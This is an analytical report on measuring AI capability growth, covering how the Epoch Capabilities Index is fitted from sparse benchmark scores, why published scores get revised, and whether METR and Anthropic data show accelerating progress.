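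In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's time-horizon series in November with messier, more open-ended and much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

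The models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because these results come from a single date, they can show that models are behind on such work but not how fast they are catching up. Repeating the same tasks with later models would give a growth rate to compare with the 3.6 months.

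## Combining benchmarks when most scores are missing

An index such as the ECI combines tests that different models took at different times, and most of the possible scores are missing. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the 6,802 in a full grid. For an early edition of the ECI, Epoch AI reported 1,123 scores for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, or 20%. The index has since grown to 240 tracked models and, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, 41 benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores to be included, which guarantees only that about 10% of the larger grid is filled.

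### Fitting capability and difficulty together

The ECI applies the same logistic curve as METR's time horizon to whole benchmarks. It treats the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$s_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

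Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. ARC-AGI therefore separates models close to 145 better, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

The method in the paper estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once, by choosing the values that minimise

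$$\sum_{m,b}\Big[s_{m,b}-\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The first sum includes only the scores that exist. The second penalizes large parameter values $\theta_j$, with strength $\lambda = 0.1$. Without this penalty, the fit would assign infinite capability to a model that scored 100% on everything, because the logistic curve never reaches 100%. The fit has 253 free parameters and only about five scores for each.

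The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI converts the result to its own scale using the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points.

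Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, a change that its *Our latest work* dates to 4 November 2026. The curve and the anchors are the same, but the new method produces a range of plausible values for each AI model and reports their average as that model's ECI. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes less scatter near 0% and 100%. The entry rule is stricter and now requires four of a model's scores to fall between 10% and 90%.

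*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a toy calculation to estimate how much less precise a model's ECI becomes as a benchmark saturates. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's private Tier 4 problems would put a model at an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would put it at 176 ± 4. The uncertainty grows by a factor of about five because the calculation assumes equal noise at every score. Under Epoch AI's new noise assumption, it would grow by a factor of 2.3, which is still enough to make the newest models the hardest to place on the ECI scale.

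### A chain of two tests

An invented example shows how the method compares models that have no test in common. Both tests have a slope of 1, and test A has a difficulty of 0.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not tested |
| Model 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Model 3 | not tested | 50% |

With a slope of 1, inverting the curve gives $C - D = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$. Model 1 is therefore at 0 and model 2 at 1.99. Model 2 scores 12% on test B, which puts it 1.99 below that test's difficulty, so test B is at 3.98. Model 3 scores 50% on test B, so it is also at 3.98. The whole gap between models 1 and 3 depends on model 2's two scores.

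Now suppose that 10% of test A's questions are unanswerable. Model 2 really solved 97.8% of the valid questions, which moves it to 3.78, and model 1 solved 55.6%, which moves it to 0.22. Model 2's result on test B hasn't changed, so test B and model 3 both move up to 5.78. The gap between models 1 and 3 is now 5.55, or 39% larger, although nothing was wrong with the test that model 3 took. (Correcting model 2 but forgetting model 1 would give a gap of 5.78.)

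Writing $L(s)$ for $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, the general formula is

$$C_3 - C_1 = \frac{L(s_{2A}) - L(s_{1A})}{\alpha_A} + \frac{L(s_{3B}) - L(s_{2B})}{\alpha_B}$$

Any error in the first fraction shifts the estimated position of model 3 and of every later model linked to the old ones through test B. A wrong slope has the same effect. If test A's slope were really 0.8, the first step would be 2.49 units instead of 1.99.

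Over a longer chain, random errors partly cancel while systematic ones add up. Four links with independent errors of about 0.3 units each give a total error of about 0.6, but four errors of 0.3 in the same direction give 1.2.

The size of the error also depends on where the linking model's scores fall. One percentage point corresponds to 0.04 units at a score of 50%, 0.09 at 88% and 0.46 at 97.8%. The best linking model would score near the middle on both tests, but such models are uncommon because people usually build a harder test when the best models have nearly saturated the old one.

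Epoch AI's early edition contains a real chain of this kind, with scores on GSM8K, the mock AIME and FrontierMath. No model listed has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Five have scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME, but all five score 82% to 92% on GSM8K and 1% to 7% on the mock AIME. Two of them, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, score almost the same on GSM8K, at 92% and 91%, but 1% and 7% on the mock AIME. On a logistic curve, 1% and 7% are as far apart as 50% and 88%. If both tests had a slope of 1, the mock AIME would be 7.0 units harder than GSM8K judging by GPT-4's scores, and 4.9 units harder judging by GPT-4o mini's.

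The actual index is less fragile than this comparison suggests. It had 36 other benchmarks connecting the same models, and least squares treats the difference between 1% and 7% as a small error of six points, so scores at the extremes have little influence on the fit. But a link made mostly of such scores barely constrains the distance between the two tests, however many models took both.

### What biases the links

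The effect of a missing score depends on why it is missing. If nobody runs GPT-5 on GSM8K because it would obviously score close to 100%, the index loses almost no information. But if a developer leaves out a benchmark because its model did badly, the remaining scores overstate the model's capability. This is selective missingness, as with secret training runs, except that here the missing values are low instead of high.

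Selective reporting could make a model look roughly one to three months more advanced than it is. The paper's fit is typically off by about 10 percentage points per score. If a model's true scores vary around the fit by that much and its developer publishes only the best four of eight, the published scores will be about 7 percentage points too high on average. For scores near 50%, this raises the model's ECI by 1.4 points if the benchmarks are as steep as ARC-AGI, and by 3.6 if they are as shallow as WeirdML. The conversion to months assumes progress of 14 ECI points a year.

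Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results. It adds scores from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published even when a model does badly. This reduces the bias, but some scores are still available only from the developer. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may understate how far behind those models are.

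Differences in test conditions add another bias. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on the mock AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but outside evaluators often don't report their prompts or settings. Ho and colleagues took the highest score when a model had several results on the same benchmark. The highest of four equally noisy results is on average about one standard deviation above the true value, so this method favors models with several reported results over models with only one.

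Epoch AI also tends to test frontier models first and covers smaller ones less consistently, as it explains in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. This is sensible for a leaderboard but makes it harder to link old benchmarks to newer ones. A mediocre model that scores 30% to 70% on both an old test and a newer one is more useful for linking them than a strong model that scores 97% on the old one.

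The problem is worst for the hardest benchmarks, because nearly all their scores are close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. The difficulty estimates may fall once better models take the benchmarks, which would also change the estimated capabilities of earlier models.

Even with complete data, a single number can only approximate many skills, though it does so better than one might expect. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. In the paper, the single capability number explains an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

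But some models are specialists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text. Gemini models show roughly the opposite pattern.

A specialized model is a poor link between two different kinds of test. Suppose model 2 in the invented chain is 0.25 units better at test A's skill than its overall capability suggests, and 0.25 worse at test B's. Its scores then exaggerate the difference between the tests, and the true gap between models 1 and 3 is 3.48 instead of the estimated 3.98. These errors tend to average out when several models with different strengths connect the same tests, but probably won't if all the models come from one developer.

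The index also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers wouldn't change. Fitting individual questions instead of average scores would solve this, but question-level results aren't available for many benchmarks.

### How stable the fit is

Ho and colleagues refitted their model under several different assumptions. Their main estimate was that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year.

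| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop random sets of benchmarks, 100 times | Median of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of results from 0.43 to 0.64 |
| Use a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% instead of a logistic curve | Explains 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% |
| Fix the scale with a different benchmark | Very small changes in capability |
| Allow models with fewer benchmark scores | Similar capabilities overall, but more outliers |
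| Add scores from before 2023 | 0.42 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Fit benchmarks that developers report separately from the rest | Capabilities 0.12 units higher on the reported ones |

The first result shows that the trend doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks, but missing scores could still distort it. The researchers removed whole benchmarks at random, while real gaps depend on which scores developers choose to publish and which tests evaluators choose to run. A more realistic test would be to hide low scores more often than high ones and measure how far the trend moves.

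Adding older data has the largest effect on the rate, which falls by 24%. Most of this drop may be real, since progress could have been slower in the earlier years. But about 100 extra scores also changed the estimates for later models. For example, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank from 1.05 units to 0.99.

The last test in the table checks for benchmark gaming. It splits 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later into nine for which at least one of eight large developers had published a score and ten for which none had. The two groups differ by 0.12 units, which is about 2.9 ECI points, or two and a half months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the paper finds no statistically significant evidence of gaming. This doesn't rule out gaming, because a test with so few benchmarks could easily miss a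 bias of two or three ECI points, and publishing a score is only a crude sign that a developer trained for the benchmark.

### Why old scores change

Because the index fits everything together, a new result can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. If we add a fourth model to the invented chain, with 80% on test A and 20% on test B, its scores alone would put test B at 2.77, whereas model 2's scores put it at 3.98. Least squares without the penalty gives 3.32, so model 3, whose only score is 50% on test B, also falls from 3.98 to 3.32.

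Published values have moved in the same way. The middle column below shows the paper's estimates, converted to ECI points using the two anchors. For models with several settings, the first column shows the value for the setting with the most reasoning.

| Model | Early edition (2025) | Paper (December 2025) | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
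| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.2 | 139.8 | 141.8 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.7 | 146.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | none | 146.9 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | none | 140.6 |

Some of the increase may come from the early edition giving a separate score for each setting of a model, while Epoch AI's September 2026 edition gave one score per model. This change is unlikely to explain the 5.7-point rise of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the early edition listed it with only one setting. Its old score is also below the September edition's 90% interval of 137.4 to 142.4.

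Revisions like these can change the conclusions readers draw from a chart. GPT-5's lead over o3 looked large in the early edition, at 5.8 points, but it was about 3.3 in the paper and 2.9 by September 2026. The estimated growth rate between o1-mini in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025 rose from 12.6 points a year in the early edition to 17.6 in the later one. The rate from GPT-4 to GPT-5 barely changed, from 10.1 to 9.9. A revision of two or three points changes a rate measured over seven months much more than one measured over more than two years.

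Rankings can change too. The September table put Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.97, just behind GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5. That score would have made it the fourth-best model on its release in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a later page from the index, gives it 152 and lists it as second at release. New scores, the change to a Bayesian model, or both could explain the difference.

The anchors can also cause revisions. Their scores are fixed, so any change in the estimated gap in capability between them stretches or shrinks the scale for every other model. If new data reduced that gap by 5%, a model at 160 would rise to 161.6 even if its own estimated capability didn't change. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September they had 162.5 and 161.7. Their order stayed the same, and a stretched scale is one possible reason that both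 rose by similar amounts.

A trend should therefore use scores from a single edition, and an analyst should save a dated copy of the data used for the trend. Combining last year's scores for old models with this year's scores for new ones counts the revisions as progress. For Kimi K2, that would add 5.7 points, or nearly five months of progress at the frontier rate.

When Epoch AI publishes a new growth rate, an analyst can see why it changed by refitting the new edition using only the models that were in the old one. The difference between the refitted rate and the old rate comes from revised scores, and the rest of the change comes from models added since.

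Lags between models are usually more stable under revision than point values. GLM-5.1 was the first Chinese model to pass GPT-5, eight months after its release, but it leads by less than a point. If revisions pushed GLM-5.1 and the next candidate, Kimi K2.6, below GPT-5, the first to pass would be Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026, and the lag would be just over nine months.

### Anthropic's version of the index

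Anthropic built the AECI by adapting Epoch AI's code and adding its own data. The index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public dataset and most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, according to the companion page on Epoch AI.

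The data therefore probably form two loosely connected blocks. One contains many developers' models and their scores on public benchmarks, and the other contains mainly Anthropic's models and their scores on internal benchmarks. Models with scores in both blocks connect them, as model 2 does in the invented chain, and the notes describe this link as sparse. If the link is off by five points, every model tested only on internal benchmarks will be five points too high or too low, however many internal benchmarks there are.

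This is the main reason why an AECI score can't be read as an ECI score. A fitted scale can be shifted and stretched freely until someone fixes it, so converting between the two would require at least

$$\text{AECI} = a + b \times \text{ECI}$$

with $a$ and $b$ estimated from models that appear on both. Suppose that two such models are 10 ECI points apart and each has an error of 2 points on the AECI. For a model 20 points above the higher of the two, the converted score would have an error of about 7 points, or six months of progress at the ECI's recent rate. The newest internal models are where people most want a conversion, and also where it is least reliable.

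Even a precise formula might not work for every model, because the two indices measure different mixtures of skills. If Anthropic's internal benchmarks leaned towards coding, for instance, Claude models would score higher relative to Gemini models on the AECI than on the ECI, and no single $a$ and $b$ could fit both. According to the notes, different reasonable selections of benchmarks can emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths.

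The AECI includes hundreds of benchmarks, but too few are hard. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has large error bars. Gaps between models tested on many of the same internal benchmarks are more trustworthy than the AECI's absolute level, because an error in the link to the public data shifts those models' scores together. To check whether progress has sped up, Anthropic uses ratios of growth rates within the AECI, which don't depend on $a$ or $b$.

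## Testing whether capability growth has sped up

In METR's January 2026 update, the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days in data since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024, or about 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 times a year. The growth rate seems to have more than doubled, but the three fits differ only in their start date, and an analyst who has already seen the data can pick a start date that exaggerates a change.

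### How a start date can exaggerate a change

In the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the horizon rose only from 3.5 minutes to about 5. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 it doubled every 151 days, but from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 it doubled every 93 days. Starting from GPT-4o gives a much faster rate because that model came at the end of a slow period, and some of the growth that followed may have been a return to the longer trend.

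The same thing can happen when the growth rate hasn't changed. Take an invented series in which capability doubles twice a year and a new model comes out every six months. Measured in doublings, the eight models should score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but by chance the fifth scores 3 and the eighth scores 8. A line through all eight has a doubling time of 170 days, close to the true 183. A line through the last four has a doubling time of 114 days, and a line through the last five has one of 140. Most people looking at the chart would start a new line at the fifth model, because the curve seems to turn upwards there.

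Short periods are noisier in general. If $n$ models are evenly spread over $T$ years, and their scores scatter around the trend with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{standard error of the slope} \approx \frac{\sigma}{T}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}}$$

Halving the period also halves the number of models, so the error grows by a factor of about 2.8. The 88.6-day figure may still be right for a short forecast, but it needs a separate test before it counts as evidence of a change.

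### What a breakpoint test adds

A two-piece fit estimates the slopes before and after a break together:

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\, t-\tau)$$

Here $y$ is capability on a scale where steady progress is a straight line, $\tau$ is the breakpoint, $b$ is the slope before it and $c$ is the change in slope. Growth after the break is $(b+c)/b$ times as fast as before. Each model falls on only one side of the break, whereas METR's nested periods include some models more than once.

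Searching for the best $\tau$ still means choosing a date after seeing the data, and a bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one. Analysts therefore compare the two with a score such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which improves with a closer fit but worsens with each extra parameter.

A bootstrap shows how much the result depends on the particular models in the sample. The analyst draws models at random from the original set, allowing duplicates, refits the trend, and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results gives an interval for the speed-up. The analyst must search for the breakpoint again each time, or the interval will be too narrow. A bootstrap can't reveal an error that affects all the models, such as a distorted scale.

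Held-out prediction is a stricter test, in which the analyst fits each candidate curve to the data up to some date and checks how well it predicts later models. A curve that bends to follow noise will fit the earlier data well but predict the later models poorly.

Even a good test needs time to detect a speed-up. Researchers can estimate how much by using synthetic data with a known break, as Ho and colleagues did for their benchmark index. The slope formula also gives a rough answer. Suppose that growth has been 14 ECI points a year, a developer releases a model every two months, and scores scatter by 2 points, about what Epoch AI's intervals for recent models imply. The table compares two possible speed-ups with the standard error of the new slope.

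| Time since the break | Standard error (points a year) | Growth doubles (+14) | Growth rises 40% (+5.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8.5 | 1.6 standard errors | 0.7 |
| 6 months | 5.4 | 2.6 standard errors | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 2.3 | 6.2 standard errors | 2.5 |

At the usual threshold of about two standard errors, a doubling of the growth rate takes around six months to detect, and a 40% rise takes most of a year. These estimates are optimistic because they assume the analyst knows the old slope and the date of the break. A single model can land clearly above the old trend line sooner, but an analyst can't tell from one model whether growth is faster or there was a one-off jump.

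### Epoch AI's tests

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier grew 90% faster from April 2024 than before. It found a smaller speed-up in METR's time horizon, which grew 40% faster from October 2024. That 40% is far less than the 120% increase found by comparing METR's trend starting in 2019 with its trend starting in 2024.

The size of the ECI break depends on old and very uncertain scores. In the table that accompanies the analysis, DeepMind's Gopher (December 2021) has an ECI of 104.0, GPT-3.5 (March 2022) has 118.6, GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) has 127.3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) has 154.0. The frontier rose 16.6 points a year after April 2024. Before that, it rose 9.9 points a year if the earlier period begins with Gopher, and 4.2 if it begins with GPT-3.5. Moving the start date by three months thus changes the speed-up from 1.7 times to 4 times.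 Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110, so neither figure deserves much weight. Epoch AI's 90% figure comes from a fit to many models and is more stable than a comparison of endpoints, but the same early models influence it.

The estimated break in April 2024 comes five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The gap may arise because the two pieces of the fitted line have to meet at the break. If capability jumped in September, the line would have to start climbing faster before then to reach the new level.

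In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration more thoroughly. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each metric. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five were smooth curves that bend upwards, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

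Epoch AI tested how well each curve predicted data held out from the fit. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later models. It then added one model at a time to the data, refitting the curves and predicting again each time. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff. It also checked whether a different curve ranked first when it dropped individual models or blocks containing a tenth of the data.

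Epoch AI also prepared each dataset in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, one by holding the best score flat until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The straight line prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

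Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The pair of lines predicted them best overall, with a one-time jump for reasoning models followed by growth two to three times as fast as for non-reasoning models. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The choice affects forecasts because the pair of lines implies steady growth after the jump, while the curves imply growth that keeps getting faster.

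On held-out data, the pair of lines predicted growth well after the break, but it didn't predict the break itself, because nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before September 2024. The three metrics also overlap, since the ECI and the mathematics index both include the mock AIME and FrontierMath.

The fourth metric, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up. Epoch AI warns that the other three metrics lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and that other kinds of work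 may not have sped up as much.

### Whether a shared fault could explain the 2024 break

Two distortions that Lewis and Fithian describe could explain why the ECI and METR's horizon both turned upwards in 2024. The ECI's newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, and METR's tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for models than those that take about 2 minutes.

The timing doesn't quite fit Fithian's explanation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were both inside that range, yet the horizon grew very slowly between them. If the shape of the scale fully explained the speed-up, fast growth should have started in 2023.

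Separate trends for each developer provide a better test. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the 2024 break in the industry frontier was really a break in OpenAI's models, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up that year. The scores in Epoch AI's table broadly support this:

| Developer | First model | Last model | ECI points a year |
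|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before reasoning models | GPT-4 (March 2023), 125.8 | GPT-4o (August 2024), 128.9 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI, reasoning models | o1-mini (September 2024), 136.4 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025), 152.0 | 12.5 |
| Anthropic, before reasoning models | Claude 2 (July 2023), 119.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.1 | 11.6 |
| Anthropic, reasoning models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 141.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), 149.9 | 11.1 |

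Each company's scores jumped by about 7.5 points when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's growth was much faster after the jump than before it, while Anthropic's was about the same. If the ECI scale were stretched above about 135, Anthropic's growth should also have appeared to speed up when its models crossed that level. So a distorted scale probably isn't the main cause of the 2024 break.

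This evidence is rough because each rate is calculated from just two models. Claude 2's interval runs from 106 to 126, and a true score of 125 would cut Anthropic's early rate to about 7 points a year. OpenAI's early rate also covers an unusually slow period. Nostalgebraist estimates that OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold, well below the ratio in the table.

### Anthropic's growth since October 2025

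The next possible break came at Anthropic. On the AECI, the company's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) followed a line, fitted to eight models, that rose 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, scored 5.8 points above that line, putting it five months ahead of the trend. The later Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the line, which is within the error.

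Mythos Preview alone couldn't establish a new growth rate. If growth sped up at some point and Mythos Preview lies on the new line, then

$$\text{speed-up} = 1 + \frac{5.8}{13.6\,\Delta t}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time in years from the break to Mythos Preview. A break at the release of Opus 4.6 implies growth 3.6 times as fast as before. A break in October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview, implies 1.85 times. And if Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, growth hadn't sped up at all.

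Opus 4.7 was some evidence for a jump, since it was newer than Mythos Preview but almost exactly on the old trend. It didn't affect Anthropic's ratio of recent to earlier growth, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the calculation uses only models that advance the frontier. This is a reasonable way to follow the frontier, but it leaves out this evidence.

Later models made a simple jump less likely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which reports the model's evaluations, put recent growth at about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, put it at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi says the estimate rose because recent unreleased models were added. He says that one could still argue from public models alone for a jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

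The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. The low end would mean almost no speed-up. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

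Besides the AECI, this judgement draws on the 11 weeks METR's staff spent at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training, algorithms and staffing. Most of those who worked on the assessment came to favour the figure of about two, although they expected diminishing returns and a dependence on growing compute to make any large acceleration difficult. They still disagreed among themselves, and readers can't check the result properly because of Anthropic's redactions.

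METR gives reasons why it could be wrong in either direction, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. It may have underestimated the acceleration for three reasons:

- Some growth rates show signs of having risen further in recent months.
- More automation of research could speed up progress again.
- AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

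It may have overestimated the acceleration for three others:

- Factors other than AI contributed to Anthropic's research progress.
- The AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers.
- Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The last two matter most for comparing series. A focus on checkable tasks means the 1.9 ratio may not apply to other skills, which could have improved more slowly. A slow earlier period would inflate the ratio even if the recent rate were correct.

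The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 matters in practice. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models hadn't reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

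### Why the industry frontier shows less acceleration

GPT-5 had an ECI of 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. The industry frontier therefore rose about 16 points a year, close to Epoch AI's trend of 14. If the frontier had started growing 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, it would have reached about 177 by September 2026.

METR's time-horizon series doesn't clearly show a new break either. The doubling time reported for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which covers public models, is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is longer than January's 88.6 days for models since 2024, but because the tasks changed, the difference is weak evidence of whether growth changed during 2026.

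The 1.9 and the 16 points a year differ in what they cover. One is for Anthropic and the other is for whichever company is ahead, and only one includes unreleased models. They also use different benchmarks and periods. The effect of each difference can be roughly checked.

METR's estimate falls from 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone to 1.4 for models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Even 1.4 is higher than the ratio of 1.14 given by the increase from 14 to 16 points a year, but an increase that small is well within the error of a one-year rate.

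Nostalgebraist thinks the speed of capability growth roughly doubled once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. In this view, the industry frontier sped up only once, because OpenAI's models already determined its slope when Anthropic's growth increased. Anthropic's faster growth then went partly into catching up with OpenAI.

**A slow earlier period.** The ECI supports the idea that Anthropic was catching up. Claude 3 Opus was the best model in Epoch AI's table in February 2024, but by early October 2025 Anthropic's best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 3.9 points behind GPT-5 Pro. Over that time the industry frontier rose 14.8 points a year and Anthropic's frontier rose 12.5. If Anthropic had kept pace with the industry, the ratio would have been about 1.6 instead of 1.9. This estimate assumes that AECI and ECI growth differ by a constant factor, which is only roughly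 plausible. It suggests that the slow earlier period explains only some of the speed-up.

The speed-up Anthropic found also appears in the ordinary ECI, as nostalgebraist points out, so internal benchmarks can't be its only source. Epoch AI's September 2026 edition scores Claude Opus 4.5 at 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.5. That is about 23 points a year, or 1.7 to 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate, depending on whether the earlier period ends with Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5. The estimate uses only two models and about six months of data, but the models are public and the tests are mostly independent.

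Both indices still measure benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used little or no Anthropic data in his comparison with real work because Anthropic hadn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. There is no comparable public check on whether Anthropic's agents improved twice as fast at the work its researchers give them.

According to The Indian Express, METR's data includes three unreleased models, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, that finished training between July and October 2026, and one from 2022. If a company's best internal models are usually ahead of its public ones, adding them only at the end of a series makes the recent slope too steep. A compute series has the same problem if its selection rule becomes stricter over time.

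dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with different sets of models. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and the gaps in score are only 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the recent rate of 29 points a year that dprkay gives for METR's trend, this is about three weeks of progress. Adding 1.65 points at the end of a one-year period would raise a speed-up of 1.7 to about 1.8. That is half of the increase to 1.9, so most of METR's estimate doesn't come from this effect.

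The redrawn chart also makes it harder to choose between a jump and faster growth. Dprkay finds that METR's data rules out a jump alone, but that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. METR's figure of 1.9 would then include both the jump and the faster growth. The 1.63 figure would be better for forecasting, because the jump wouldn't recur every year.

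**Release dates and training dates.** A public model enters a trend when the company releases it, but an unreleased model needs some other date, such as the end of training. If a series mixes the two, its newest models appear too early. Suppose an index rose 29 points in the year before the newest model finished training, and the model would have come out two months later. Counted to the release date, the same rise would take 14 months, or about 25 points a year. That would reduce a speed-up of 1.9 to about 1.6.

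Using release dates throughout doesn't fully solve the problem. If capability grows at a rate $b$ by training date, and the delay before release is $L$, then growth by release date is

$$\frac{b}{1 + dL/dt}$$

A growing delay between the end of training and release makes public progress look slower than internal progress, while a constant delay doesn't. If the delay rose by three months over a year, real growth of 29 points a year would appear as 23. Several companies held back or restricted models in 2026, so longer delays may explain part of the gap between Anthropic's internal trend and the public frontier. An analyst could test this by plotting every model twice, once by the date its training ended and once by its release date.

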